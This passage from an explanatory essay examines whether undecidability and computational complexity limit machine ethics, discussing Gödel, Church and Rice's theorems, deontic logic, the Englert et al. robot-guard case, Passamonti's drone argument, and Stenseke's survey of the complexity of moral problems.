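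0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8.

This is less than 7, so on utilitarian grounds the doctor should offer the drug. With any finite number of options and exact figures for each, a machine can do the same sum for every option and choose the one with the highest result.

We can also use the theory to answer general questions. If p is the probability that surgery succeeds, surgery is at least as good as the drug when 10p + 2(1 − p) ≥ 7, or p ≥ 0.625. Another general question is whether some way of dividing a budget between two hospitals would leave every group of patients better off. These questions are about all or some real numbers, but Tarski's algorithm can answer them as long as they use only addition, multiplication and comparison. The theory defines a right option as one that no other available option beats, so we can replace "right" with a comparison of numbers wherever it occurs. Every moral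 question in the theory then becomes a question about real numbers that the algorithm can settle, so the theory is complete and has no Gödel sentence.

Tarski's method can take impractically long on complicated questions, though comparing a finite list of totals is quick. Tarski's result also depends on the theory's language. If the theory makes general claims about populations of every possible size, and multiplies the number of people by their average wellbeing, it can pick out the whole numbers among the real numbers, and Gödel's theorem then applies. Even then, choosing between two particular populations with known levels of wellbeing only requires comparing two totals.

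Real doctors rarely have exact figures for wellbeing. But mistaken or missing figures are a problem of measurement, and even a complete theory gives wrong verdicts when the figures are wrong.

In *Ethics in Computing*, a bachelor's thesis in mathematics and philosophy, Hale (2019) argues that computable procedures could match the verdicts of utilitarianism and Kantian ethics closely enough for practical use, but never exactly. One obstacle he describes is that an expected value may not exist. The Cauchy distribution, for example, looks like an ordinary bell curve but makes extreme values so likely that it has no average. If the wellbeing that results from an action followed this distribution, a utilitarian would have no expected value to compare. Hale also mentions Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows that no rule can turn individual rankings of three or more options into a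 collective ranking while meeting a few plausible conditions. Both obstacles would remain if a person made the decision instead of an algorithm.

### A moral question that depends on an equation

Undecidability can still enter a moral question through the facts. Suppose a button starts a machine that tries every combination of whole numbers in a certain equation. As soon as someone presses the button, a donor will pay for a child's eye operation. If the machine finds a solution, it releases a poison that kills a thousand people. If it never finds one, it does no harm. Assuming the machine never wears out and nothing else matters morally, pressing the button is right if and only if the equation has no whole-number solution.

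There could be a button like this for every equation. Matiyasevich's theorem about such equations implies that no algorithm can tell, for every button, whether pressing it is right. His work also shows how to turn a Gödel sentence into the claim that a particular equation has no solution. If a formal moral theory is consistent, contains enough arithmetic and includes the principle about the buttons, then the equation corresponding to its Gödel sentence has no solution. Pressing the button for that equation is therefore right, but the theory cannot prove that it is.

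This is a moral truth that a machine limited to the theory cannot prove, so the fourth step of the argument can be true. But the undecidability comes entirely from the arithmetic. Nobody is unsure whether an eye operation is worth a thousand deaths, and anyone who learned that the equation has no solution would know at once that pressing the button is right. *FULRTA 2* contains numerous errors, according to its abstract, but it makes the general point well in denying that arithmetic can "do moral work". In the example, the moral content comes from the principle about the buttons, which is not in question.

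The same holds for any theory that defines "right" in non-moral terms. Each of its moral statements has a non-moral translation, and the theory decides one exactly when it decides the other.

People face the problem of the button too. A person who cannot tell whether the equation has a solution cannot tell whether pressing the button is right, and must decide without knowing. Mathematicians might eventually find a proof from stronger axioms, but a machine with the same axioms could find it as well.

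This also answers Uzan's question about truths that no machine can ever prove. Gödel's theorem shows that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic has some button it cannot judge, but it does not show that any single button is beyond all such systems. A stronger system could judge the first system's button correctly and fail on another. Showing that some moral truth is beyond every machine would require ruling out every good reason for new axioms that a machine could ever use, which the theorem does not do.

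The example also requires a machine that can run forever. If the machine were certain to break down within a century, it could try only a finite number of combinations, and a calculation could in principle establish whether any of them is a solution.

### Deriving verdicts from moral premises

Even if we do not ask which moral principles are true, we may want to know what follows from them. Church's theorem applies to this question, and how much it matters depends on the logic that the principles require.

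Deontic logic is the logic of "ought" and "may". Its modern form goes back to a 1951 paper by the Finnish philosopher G. H. von Wright, who gave a decision procedure for his system. In the standard propositional version, O(p) means "it ought to be that p", and O(q) follows from O(p) and O(if p then q). If Anna ought to visit her father, and it ought to be that she brings his medicine if she visits him, then she ought to bring his medicine. Another axiom rules out having both O(p) and O(not p).

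Logicians interpret O(p) as the claim that p is true in every ideal alternative to the present situation. To test whether a formula is a law of this logic, an algorithm searches for a counterexample, which is a collection of situations that includes one where the formula is false. Only the truth or falsity of the formula's parts matters in each situation, so the algorithm can treat situations that agree on all the parts as one. If a formula with n parts has a counterexample, it therefore has one with at most 2ⁿ situations, or 1,024 for ten parts. There are finitely many collections up to this size to check, so propositional deontic logic is decidable, although the check may take a long time.

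But this logic treats "Anna keeps her promise to Ben" as a single unit. It cannot express the general principle that everyone ought to keep every promise they have made to anyone. Reasoning from such principles requires first-order logic, which can express "everyone", "someone" and relations between people. By Church's theorem, whether a verdict follows from first-order premises is only semi-decidable. A search through the proofs will eventually confirm that Anna ought to pay Ben if the premises imply it, but may never end if they don't.

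This makes permissions harder to establish than prohibitions under codes that permit whatever they do not forbid. Many people and legal systems follow this rule. A machine can establish that an act is prohibited by finding a proof. To establish that an act is permitted, it must show that no proof of a prohibition exists, and no algorithm can do this in every case where there is no such proof.

Church's theorem covers first-order premises in general, but many particular moral codes are easier to decide. If a hospital's rules apply only to the 200 patients on a list, a rule about "every patient" is short for a long statement about each of them. If the rules' other general terms also range over fixed finite lists, propositional logic, which is decidable, is enough. The theorem applies equally to subjects other than morality, so whether a conclusion follows from first-order premises about taxes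 or family trees is also undecidable in general.

### Baek's definition of goodness

A more ambitious proposal is that undecidability is part of what goodness is. In *How to Solve Moral Conundrums with Computability Theory*, Baek (2018) acknowledges that people have used Gödel's theorem "to prove God, to disprove God" and for much else, but thinks it has real applications in moral philosophy.

Baek starts from free will. A person can notice an impulse and reflect on it instead of acting on it, which he compares to a program that takes its own text as input. He argues that people are free for the same reason that the halting problem is uncomputable. He then defines goodness as uncomputability, a good action as "an arbitrary Turing machine", and a bad action as a Turing machine that purports to solve the halting problem. The idea is that a bad action treats a free person as if one could compute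 what they are. His example is racism, which reduces people to fixed stereotypes.

Baek uses these definitions and Rice's theorem, which generalises the halting result, to derive that no algorithm can recognise a good action as good. He also derives from the definitions that an algorithm can recognise a bad action as bad, and he infers that harm is predictable but real benefit is not.

Baek uses this to explain a puzzle about having children. Many people think there are reasons not to create someone who would be miserable, but no reasons to create someone who would have a good life. On his account, we can predict the misery but not the good life, so only the misery gives us a reason. He considers the objection that saving a drowning child is a predictable benefit, and replies that this counts as avoiding harm. Gifts and friendly smiles also have predictable benefits, but he calls those benefits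 shallow because an algorithm can produce them.

The derivation misuses the word "arbitrary". In Rice's theorem, it means that the claim applies to all programs. An arbitrary Turing machine is not a special kind of machine, just as an arbitrary triangle is not a special kind of triangle. The theorem shows only that no single method works for all programs.

Baek's claim about bad actions creates a further difficulty. He describes an algorithm that outputs 1 for every bad action and 0 for every other action. Swapping the outputs gives an algorithm that recognises every action that is not bad. So if every action is either good or bad, an algorithm can recognise the good ones too. In reply to a similar worry, Baek says that a figure and its background need not convey the same information. This is true of some semi-decidable classes, but he claims that badness is decidable, and if a class is decidable,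 so is its complement.

He could avoid this result by allowing actions that are neither good nor bad, but his conclusions would still depend on defining goodness as uncomputability. A utilitarian, who thinks that wellbeing is what is good, has no reason to accept that definition, and no theorem about computation provides one.

### Silence, dilemmas and disagreement

Ethical theories often fail to settle moral questions, usually for a simpler reason than incompleteness in Gödel's sense.

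A theory may simply not cover something. Suppose a moral code has only two principles, which forbid killing people and breaking promises. It neither proves nor refutes the statement that eating meat is wrong. If that statement belongs to the code's language, the code is incomplete by the logicians' definition, but we can see this without Gödel's theorem. Someone can also fill this gap by adding a principle about animals, whereas in arithmetic filling one gap always leaves another.

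A moral theory can leave a question undecided without having missed a truth. Wolchover explains that one can settle an undecidable statement either way by adding different axioms. Euclid's other axioms, for example, neither prove nor refute his parallel postulate. Adding the postulate gives one consistent geometry, adding its negation gives another, and both are legitimate. A Gödel sentence differs because we know that it is true if the system is consistent. To show that a moral theory has missed a truth, one needs a reason to think the undecided question has a right answer, and that reason has to come from ethics.

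In a dilemma, a moral theory implies too much, which is closer to inconsistency than to incompleteness. Suppose Anna has promised to be with her father during his operation and to give evidence at a friend's trial, and both fall on the same morning. The unqualified rule "keep your promises" implies that she ought to do both, though she cannot. In standard deontic logic, her two duties and the fact that she cannot fulfil both together imply a contradiction.

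Kant and Mill thought a correct moral theory would never produce such a conflict. Ruth Barcan Marcus and Bas van Fraassen thought real dilemmas exist, and van Fraassen proposed a weaker deontic logic in which conflicting duties do not lead to a contradiction. Marcus argued in 1980 that a dilemma does not show a code is inconsistent. She defined a code as consistent if people could obey all its rules at once in some possible circumstances. Anna, for example, could have kept both promises if the trial had been a day later. Whichever side is right, discovering an unprovable statement would not help Anna decide.

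Two moral theories can disagree even if both are complete. Suppose a surgeon could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and transplanting his organs. A simple utilitarian theory may imply that she should, while a theory of rights forbids it. Both theories yield an answer. Uzan compares such differences to the one between Aristotle's physics and Newton's, which are incompatible although both start from postulates. The utilitarian and the defender of rights disagree about which axioms to accept, and a proof that one theory is incomplete would give neither of them a reason to adopt the other's theory.

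### Consistency and justification

Gödel's second theorem implies that a moral code cannot prove its own consistency if it meets the theorem's conditions. Someone might infer that nobody can justify such a code.

But a proof that a moral code is consistent would show only that the code does not contradict itself, not that it is good. "Always do what the strongest person wants" may be consistent if the strongest person never wants incompatible things, and this would not give anyone a reason to obey it.

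A code's proof of its own consistency would not help either, because an inconsistent code proves everything, including that it is consistent. We can show from the outside that a small code is consistent by describing a possible situation in which people obey all its rules, as Marcus's definition suggests. For a code that includes arithmetic, we can prove consistency in a stronger theory, as Gentzen did for Peano arithmetic.

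In *The Ethics of Logic*, Barcsák (2025) starts from Gödel's 1951 lecture and asks whether using formal systems itself leads to ethical commitments. On his view, reasoning whose consistency cannot be known from within calls for an ethical commitment to it. Perhaps everyone who reasons makes this commitment, but it doesn't show which moral code is justified, because a utilitarian, a Kantian and a mathematician who never thinks about ethics would all have to make it.

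### Incompleteness as an analogy

Someone who finds Uzan's idea attractive would do best to drop the claim that Gödel's theorem applies to ethics and offer incompleteness only as an analogy. People already draw the analogy in the other direction, describing logic in moral terms. Cook (2021), in *Logic in moral terminology*, passes on a suggestion from a priest, John Rickert, that a system which proves something false commits a sin of commission, and a system which leaves a truth unproved commits a sin of omission. This helps people remember the difference between soundness and completeness, but nobody takes it as evidence that moral concepts literally apply to arithmetic.

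As an analogy, incompleteness stands for the familiar fact that people who write a moral code cannot foresee every case. When a new case arises, someone has to go beyond the code, and the code does not determine how. For example, doctors could for a long time treat a permanent stop in heartbeat and breathing as death. Then ventilators made it possible to keep the heart beating in patients whose brains had irreversibly stopped working. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed a new criterion, based on the loss of brain function, that it could not have derived from the old one.

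The example supports the claim about codes, but it also shows where the analogy is weak. The old criterion did give an answer. It counted the patients as alive because their hearts were beating, and the committee thought this was wrong. Complaints about rigid rules are often about rules that cover the new case but give a bad verdict. In logical terms, such rules are unsound rather than incomplete. A complete code is easy to write if we don't mind bad verdicts, since "Every action is permitted" answers every question about what is permitted.

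Gödel's reasoning also shows how to extend a system. If we have good reason to think the system is consistent, we have equally good reason to add its Gödel sentence. By contrast, doctors who saw that the old criterion of death was inadequate had to work out what should replace it, and people still disagree about brain death.

The analogy gives even less support to the claim that only people can make such extensions. Uzan may be right that AI systems mostly apply principles people have given them, but this describes how people use the systems. A program can also propose a new principle, test it against cases people have already judged and revise it if the results are unacceptable, none of which Gödel's theorem prevents.

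## Can there be a right choice that no machine can reliably find?

If pressing a button is right only when an equation has no solution, the moral question is undecidable because the factual question is. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) presents a more elaborate case of this kind, in which a robot has to decide what to do with a suspect. The paper tests a claim people sometimes make for autonomous weapons, that engineers can make them morally superior to human soldiers by programming them with rules such as the Geneva Conventions. It responds to this claim with four variants of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about where to send a runaway railway vehicle.

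### Three cases that defeat people too

In the first case, the trolley is rolling towards a group of playing children. Someone at the junction can switch it to another track, where it will severely injure some workmen. Englert and colleagues think that neither choice is absolutely right, though one may be the lesser evil. A utilitarian would reply that the lesser evil is the right choice.

In the second case, the switch already points to an abandoned track, where the trolley will slow down harmlessly. A notorious villainess stands next to the switch, ready to send the trolley towards the workers, and an onlooker can stop her only by shooting her. At that moment she is deciding to give up evil, so a shot would injure her and save nobody. This case assumes that she is free to decide either way, but the argument is not meant to depend on free will. In the third case she therefore does pull the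 lever, but the switch has rusted and won't move. A shot would again be useless, and the onlooker would need only one more piece of information to know this.

A person does no better than a robot in any of these cases. The fourth case is different because the robot has everything it could be given.

### The engineer and the switch

The railway repairs the rusty switch and orders an automatic control for it. The engineer who built the control turns out to be the villainess, who says she has reformed. Her software might send a train onto a track where people are working, perhaps on a certain date or after a certain sequence of signals. But she delivers the device in person and hands over the complete source code.

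A robot has to hold her until it has checked the software. If no input ever makes the software direct a train onto a closed track, the robot must eventually release her and let her install it. If some input does, she must stay in custody. (The authors set aside the possibility that she made an honest programming mistake.) The case meets four conditions:

1. Exactly one of the two choices is right.
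2. The robot has all the information.
3. Everything happens deterministically, so the code settles which choice is right.
4. No algorithm always finds the right choice.

The paper states the fourth condition more strongly, as "fundamentally impossible for a computer to even recognize the right choice", but proves only the weaker version, that no robot can be right about every engineer. A robot can still be right about any one engineer, if only by luck.

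The second condition also needs care, because the robot may not know the answer even though it has the code that determines it.

### Proposition 10

The railway needs to know whether its control software will ever execute the instruction that sends a train towards the workers. It doesn't need to know whether the software will stop, because control software is supposed to keep running. Many programs contain instructions that they execute rarely or never. For example, Apple's programmers hid pictures of the engineering team in the Macintosh SE, and some viruses become active only on a certain date.

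In the last version of the case, the engineer also promises that her software runs in linear time, meaning that, for some known number c, it processes any input of n binary digits in at most c × n + c steps. If c is 5, an input of 100 digits takes at most 505 steps. The promise rules out endless loops, so it might seem to rule out the halting problem too.

Proposition 10 of the paper shows that no algorithm can determine, for every program that meets such a guarantee and every instruction in it, whether some input makes the program execute that instruction.

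The proof turns questions about halting into questions of this kind. Take any program B and any input y for it. Then write a program A that contains both and does the following:

1. A receives an input that is n digits long.
2. A simulates the first n steps of B running on y.
3. If B stops within those n steps, A executes the instruction i and ends.
4. If B has not stopped by then, A ends without executing i.

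Only the length of the input matters, because it determines how long A simulates B. If B stops after 1,000 steps, A reaches i on every input of at least 1,000 digits and on no shorter one. If B never stops, A never reaches i on any input. A therefore executes i on some input if and only if B halts on y. An algorithm that could always answer the robot's question would decide the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

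The engineer's promise also holds for A. A can simulate n steps in time proportional to n if it counts the steps quickly enough, and the paper cites a 1982 counting method that does this. Each run of A is therefore short, but there are infinitely many possible inputs, and each run shows only whether B has stopped by a certain step.

For example, B could search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If i is the lethal instruction, the software is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Even if the robot had the whole text of this short program, nobody could at present tell it whether to release the engineer.

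### Which mistakes can the robot avoid?

The robot can test the software on every input in order of length. Because of the engineer's promise, each test ends. Without the promise, the robot could run many tests in rotation so that an endless one wouldn't block the others. If the software is malicious, the robot will eventually find an input that reveals it. If the software is harmless, every test goes well, but there is always a longer input to try. Englert and colleagues deliberately gave the robot unlimited time, and pointed out that limiting how long it may hold an innocent person would only make its task harder.

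Testing can therefore confirm that software is malicious but not that it is harmless. To release anyone, the robot can instead search for a proof, in some sound formal system, that no input leads to the lethal instruction, and let the engineer install the software once it finds one.

A robot that installs only software it has proved safe will never install malicious software. But it will detain some innocent engineers forever. Otherwise, it could settle every case by searching for proofs while testing inputs, and no algorithm can settle every case. A stronger formal system would let the robot release more innocent engineers, but never all of them.

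A more lenient robot might release anyone whose software passes the first million tests. It would release every innocent engineer, but also some guilty ones, because malicious software may fail only on a longer input. No rule avoids both kinds of mistake in every case, but the robot's designers can choose which kind it will make.

The story makes caution look more harmful than it usually is, because it ties two decisions together. The robot could refuse to install the software and still let the engineer go home. If the software was harmless, the railway would lose a useful device, but nobody would be in prison because of an unsolved problem about prime numbers.

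### The military version

In a version of the case adapted to weapons, cars drive themselves in convoys, and terrorists have altered the software of some convoys to make them crash. Army drones land on suspicious vehicles and check the program. The drones must stop the convoy with deadly force if and only if the program is malicious.

The drone's case resembles the engineer's but differs in a way the paper doesn't discuss. A drone can hold its fire while it tests inputs, until it finds one that would make the program cause a crash. With unlimited time, it would eventually fire on every malicious convoy and never on an innocent one. It could not always establish that a convoy was innocent, but it wouldn't need to, since holding fire is the right choice for an innocent convoy. The robot at the railway starts by detaining the engineer, so it treats an innocent engineer rightly only if it can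 confirm that her software is harmless.

Undecidability alone therefore does not make the drone act wrongly. The danger is that a malicious convoy will crash before the drone finds the input that reveals its malice, but a drone can also run out of time on a decidable question.

### Finite memory

Proposition 10 is about programs with unlimited memory. The program A in the proof may need more and more memory as its simulations get longer, but the computer that controls a real railway switch has a fixed number of bits and therefore only finitely many possible states. A checking program can begin with the starting state, list every state that some signal could lead to next, and continue until no new ones appear. If the computer doesn't execute the lethal instruction in any of these states, the software is safe. The safety of a real switch's software is therefore decidable in principle.

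This objection is correct, but it helps the robot little in practice. One kilobyte of memory is 8,192 bits, which allows 2⁸¹⁹² states, a number with 2,467 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has only about 80 digits, so no computer could list all those states. Many actual programs can reach only a small fraction of their possible states, or have a structure that makes a complete list unnecessary, but a robot that has to judge every program cannot rely on either.

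Another impossibility result does not need unlimited memory. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann (2021), in *Impossibility Results for the Online Verification of Ethical and Legal Behaviour*, called the engineer's case "a somewhat special problem" and looked for something more general. They imagined an observer with a checking module that examines the programs and data of two robots and reports whether the message one is about to send to the other is ethical. If the module is small and fast enough for the robots to run, someone can build a robot that applies it to its own next message. The robot sends an unethical message if the module reports "ethical" and an ethical one if it reports "unethical", so the module is wrong in both cases, however it works inside.

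The construction is the same as in the halting proof, and it works only if the robot can use the module. The argument doesn't apply to a checking program that is too large for the switch to run, because the engineer can't build that program into the switch and make the switch do the opposite of what it predicts. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann suggest limiting the programs that robots may use, which would also prevent the construction.

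### Human guards

In the first version of the engineer's case, a person checks the code by hand. Englert and colleagues explicitly make no claim about whether she can always make the right choice, so their proof cannot show that a robot would be a worse guard than a person.

A person who could judge every such program correctly could solve the halting problem. Lucas's argument also requires people to have this ability, and nobody has shown that they do. A human guard who received the Goldbach program could run tests, look for a proof and ask mathematicians, but she still wouldn't know what to do.

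She could also question the engineer and ask former colleagues whether the engineer had really changed. Their answers might be good evidence, and a sensible guard would use them. But they would only make one conclusion more probable, and a machine can also take testimony into account. When neither guard can find the answer, both have to decide which mistake would be worse.

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023), Stenseke surveys many limits of this kind, including some on planning and learning, and concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. He thinks developers should aim for the best machine they can build with limited resources. He adds that the limits also apply to people to the extent that human minds are computational. So a railway choosing between a human guard and a robot should find out which makes fewer or less serious mistakes, and the theorem doesn't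 help with that.

### Does the robot fail in its duty?

Englert and colleagues conclude that autonomous weapons "cannot always act morally", even when a morally acceptable choice exists. Whether this follows depends on what morality requires of an agent that cannot find out which choice is right.

Many philosophers accept the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The robot can release the engineer or detain her, and one of these is right, but it has no method for choosing the right one in every case.

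Philosophers have debated a similar problem about objective consequentialism, the view that we ought to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences. In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism* (1997), Howard-Snyder argued that this view violates the principle that "ought" implies "can", because it demands something we cannot do. She compared it to playing chess against Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion. She could make each move in a series that would beat him, but she could not beat him. Similarly, we may be able to perform the action that would turn out best without being able to bring about the best result. Erik Carlson and Mozaffar Qizilbash objected that "can" and "ought" each have more than one sense, and Howard-Snyder replied in *Response to Carlson and Qizilbash* (1999). Andrić later argued that objective consequentialism is compatible with the principle.

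The robot's case depends on the same distinction. If its duty is to do what is in fact right, every robot guard will violate that duty in some cases, but so will a careful doctor whose patient dies of an allergy that no test could have detected. If its duty is instead to choose well given what it can find out, the robot might never violate it. It could test the software, look for a proof and, if it found none, choose the option that would do less harm if wrong. Proposition 10 does not show that this would be immoral.

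Stenseke favours a standard closer to the second one. He argues that a moral theory meant to guide action should set only problems that its followers can solve with the resources they have. An objective consequentialist could agree that people need simpler decision rules and still maintain that an action is right only if it has the best outcome.

### Rare cases and deliberate ones

Undecidability is about the worst case, and the paper acknowledges that the cases a robot gets wrong may be rare and artificial. It also considers whether an algorithm could judge most programs correctly, but that question is hard even to state, because there are infinitely many programs and the proportion that are difficult depends on how programs are written as text. Switching between two standard ways of encoding letters can make an exponential difference.

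The rarity of difficult programs would be more reassuring if the robot received its programs at random, but a malicious engineer chooses hers. If she knows how the robot works, she can even write software that, given an input of n digits, simulates the first n steps of the robot's examination of that same software and executes the lethal instruction if the robot has approved it within those steps. The software is therefore lethal if the robot ever approves it. If the robot never does, the software is harmless and the robot has kept it out needlessly.

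This is a good reason to take the worst case seriously, but the trick fails against a robot that installs only software it has proved safe. Such a robot never approves the engineer's program, so the engineer gains nothing by writing it. An honest engineer can instead write a program that is easy to check.

Nothing in the proof involves weighing one consideration against another, though some journalists took the result to be about moral reasoning in general. Big Think's *Robot Algorithms Can’t Answer Ethical Dilemmas, Say Programmers and Ethicists* explained the halting problem as one in which countervailing possibilities endlessly complicate moral calculations. The moral question in the engineer's case is easy, since everyone agrees that the software must not send trains towards people. The robot can have this rule from the start and still be unable to tell whether the software will break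 it.

### Excuses and proofs

The paper warns of a more dangerous misuse of its theorem. If an autonomous weapon killed civilians, the government responsible might call the deaths a regrettable exception that was provably unavoidable. The theorem would not support this excuse. It shows that every program of this kind fails in some case, but not that any particular failure was unavoidable, because a different program would have handled that case correctly. People also chose to use the weapon and decided what it would do when it could not tell friend from foe.

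Englert and colleagues think it would be best never to develop such weapons, and they support calls for a ban. The theorem adds little to the case for a ban, since it applies equally to railway software. Their concern about responsibility is more specific to weapons. If a weapon has no operator and nobody can trace its owner, a government can use it to commit crimes without having to answer for them. They therefore recommend that every autonomous robot have a registered legal custodian and that intelligent machines keep records that nobody can secretly alter.

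They recommend that software producers supply a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. A computer can always finish checking a proof, even though the search for one may never end. The engineer would have to supply a proof with her source code, and the robot would install the software only if every step of the proof was correct. The technology site Motherboard thought this recommendation could be worthwhile, since the halting problem does not rule out proofs about particular programs. Some harmless programs would still have no proof, and the railway would have to do without them, but it has good reason not to install software if the engineer who wrote it cannot show why it is safe.

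## Could a machine compute forever and never reach a moral decision?

The robot at the railway had to predict what another person's program would do. In a 2024 essay, Massimo Passamonti argued that the halting problem also affects a machine's own moral reasoning. He thinks that a machine might compute forever without deciding what to do, and that it therefore cannot be a moral agent. His argument is about machines that infer their moral principles from data, not those whose programmers write the principles down.

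### Passamonti's argument

The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A moral question asks whether an act has some moral property, such as being wrong, and whether the answer fits the agent's earlier commitments.
2. An artificial agent answers such a question by running a program.
3. A moral agent must reach a decision in every case, and in time to act on it.
4. A "Moral Checking Machine" would tell, for any artificial agent and any moral question, whether the agent will reach a decision. It would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.
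5. An artificial agent may therefore fail to decide.
6. So it is not a moral agent.

Passamonti's example is a military drone whose target is hiding behind human shields. The drone has to choose between striking and aborting, and it may never finish computing which is right. He claims that a human operator would always decide.

The first step suggests how a machine could get stuck. Suppose an agent states its commitments in first-order logic and acts on a verdict only after establishing that it doesn't contradict them. If the agent checks by searching for a contradiction, the search will end if there is one but otherwise run forever, so the agent will never act on a verdict that fits its commitments.

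### What follows if there is no general checker?

The fourth step is correct if any program can count as an agent. For any program B, we can build an agent that runs B before it answers the question "Is lying wrong?" The agent reaches an answer if and only if B halts. A checker that worked for every agent would therefore solve the halting problem.

But the fifth step does not follow. An agent that calls every act wrong always reaches a decision, even though no general checker exists. The theorem shows only that no single checker works for all agents. To show that a particular drone might compute forever, Passamonti would have to examine that drone's program. He might find a fault like the endless search for contradictions, or he might find a proof that the program always finishes.

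An agent may reach a decision even if nobody can predict whether it will. A jury that retires on Monday may have no idea whether it will agree, and then return a verdict on Wednesday. If moral agency required that someone could always predict whether the agent will decide, people would not be moral agents either, since nobody has a method for predicting whether any given person will make up their mind.

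Passamonti does not argue for his claim that a human operator would always decide. People sometimes hesitate until it is too late to act. If an operator who hesitates too long has in effect decided not to strike, then so has a drone that is still computing when its target drives away.

### A drone with a deadline

Suppose the drone's engineers allow it 200 milliseconds to evaluate a strike. Its program does the following:

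1. It sets the planned action to "abort".
2. It starts a timer and begins the evaluation.
3. If the evaluation finishes in time and finds that the strike is permissible, it changes the planned action to "strike".
4. As soon as the evaluation finishes or the timer reaches 200 milliseconds, the drone carries out the planned action.

This drone always decides within a fifth of a second because a timer interrupts its evaluation, which might otherwise run forever.

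This does not contradict the halting theorem, because the timer shows only whether the evaluation finished within a certain number of steps, not whether it would ever have finished. Whether a program finishes within a given number of steps is always decidable, since one can run it for that many steps and check. If the drone's processor carries out a billion steps per second, the limit is 200 million steps.

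Passamonti's own requirement that an agent decide in time therefore weakens his argument. The halting problem is about whether a program would ever stop if it had unlimited time. An agent with a deadline doesn't need to know whether its evaluation would have finished later.

Engineers can also guarantee that a program stops by writing it in a language that allows only bounded loops, in which the number of repetitions is fixed before the loop begins. The program can calculate this number from its input, but it cannot repeat a step until an answer turns up.

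The restriction does exclude some calculations. If we number all the programs in the language that turn one whole number into another, we can define f(n) as the output of program n on input n, plus 1. An ordinary programming language can compute f, and the computation always ends. But no program in the restricted language computes f, because the output of program n on input n differs from f(n). This matters little for the drone, since any function that bounded loops cannot compute takes far too long on large inputs to be useful in a battle.

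Language models learn from data, so they are the sort of machine Passamonti has in mind, and they also stop if their output has a fixed limit. The model does a finite amount of arithmetic for each piece of text, and the program running it ends the output at the maximum length. Training changes the numbers in the arithmetic but does not remove the limit, so we can know that the model will stop without understanding what values it has learned.

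The model may stop in the middle of a sentence, before giving a verdict. A program that keeps calling the model until it gets a clear answer could run forever. Engineers therefore need to limit the whole process and specify what happens if it ends without a verdict.

### Is a default a decision?

Passamonti could reply that the drone has not made a decision if it aborts by default when the timer runs out, because it has not determined whether the strike would be wrong.

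The drone has settled what to do without answering the moral question, and people often have to do the same. If an operator cannot tell in time whether the people around a target are civilians, she may call off the strike for that reason. This is a moral decision, although she still doesn't know whether the strike would have been permissible. If moral agency required answering every moral question before acting, the operator would not be a moral agent either.

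The operator chose to be cautious, whereas the engineers chose the drone's default, so someone might conclude that the engineers really made the decision to abort. This objection is about who is responsible for a machine's principles, and it would apply just as well to a drone that always finished its evaluation.

The drone could also choose its own default. It could spend the first 20 milliseconds calculating whether a mistaken strike or a mistaken abort would do more harm, and the remaining 180 on the full evaluation. If the evaluation didn't finish in time, the drone would default to the option that would do less harm if mistaken.

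Still, the reply is right that always reaching a decision is not much of an achievement, since an agent that answers "wrong" to every question does so without any moral judgement.

### The cost of a guaranteed answer

A machine that always answers in time will sometimes answer wrongly. Suppose the drone's target is about to fire a rocket at a town, and the apparent human shields are shop dummies. The evaluation would reveal this after 300 milliseconds, but the drone aborts after 200, and the rocket kills people. A longer deadline would prevent this mistake, but it would also give other targets more time to fire.

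Aborting can also be dangerous. A ventilator that switches itself off when its software is uncertain will kill the patient. Engineers have to choose a default for each use, and they may choose badly.

Stenseke raises a related problem about quick moral rules. People may trust a rule because it has worked well before, but they cannot know whether another rule would have worked better unless someone compares them. He calls this "optimistic conservatism". The philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished the intuitive thinking of a "prole" from the critical thinking of an "archangel", and a person or machine capable of both has to work out when to switch, which also takes time. Designers can set a time limit in advance to avoid an endless series of decisions about how long to deliberate, but the limit will be wrong for some cases.

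### Undecidable and intractable problems

Passamonti calls moral reasoning intractable for these machines because of the halting problem, but this confuses intractability with undecidability. The halting problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can solve every case of it, however long it runs. An algorithm may solve every case of an intractable problem, but it takes too long on large ones.

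Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. Stenseke explains the difference between tractable and intractable problems with a salad bar. If each ingredient adds a fixed amount to the taste, one can make the best salad by considering each ingredient once. But sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may both be delicious and taste awful together. If any combination can have a surprising taste, one has to consider all of them. With 30 ingredients there are 2³⁰ − 1, or 1,073,741,823, possible salads, and imagining them all at one per second would take about 34 years.

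At a billion salads per second, 50 ingredients would take 13 days and 60 would take about 37 years. (Stenseke gives 37 billion years for 60, but that is the figure for one salad per second.) A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more ingredients in the same time. The problem is still decidable, because the search always ends.

For a drone, intractability is the more realistic danger. An evaluation that is certain to finish in 37 years is as useless to it as one that never finishes. A deadline produces a decision in either case, but that decision may be wrong.

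### How hard are particular moral problems?

Stenseke's 2024 survey applies this kind of analysis to consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, without asking which theory is true. Stenseke takes problems that followers of each theory face, states them precisely enough for a computer, and collects results about how many steps or how much memory they require. Most of the results concern exact solutions in the worst case.

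Some of the results classify problems as NP-hard or PSPACE-complete. A problem is NP-hard if it is at least as hard as every yes-or-no problem whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, and most computer scientists believe that these are harder still. The claim that NP-hard problems are intractable depends on the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP, which Stenseke assumes and nearly all specialists accept.

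| Moral problem | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| Choose the best of n actions, given the value of each | n values to compare |
| Choose the best combination of n actions, given the value of each combination | 2ⁿ − 1 values to compare |
| Calculate the probability of an outcome from a network of causes | NP-hard |
| Find the best plan for a limited number of steps, with incomplete information | PSPACE-complete |
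| Find the best plan with no limit on the number of steps, with incomplete information | Undecidable |
| Check whether a plan includes a forbidden act | Proportional to the length of the plan |
| Find the stable arrangement between people that has the greatest total benefit | NP-hard |

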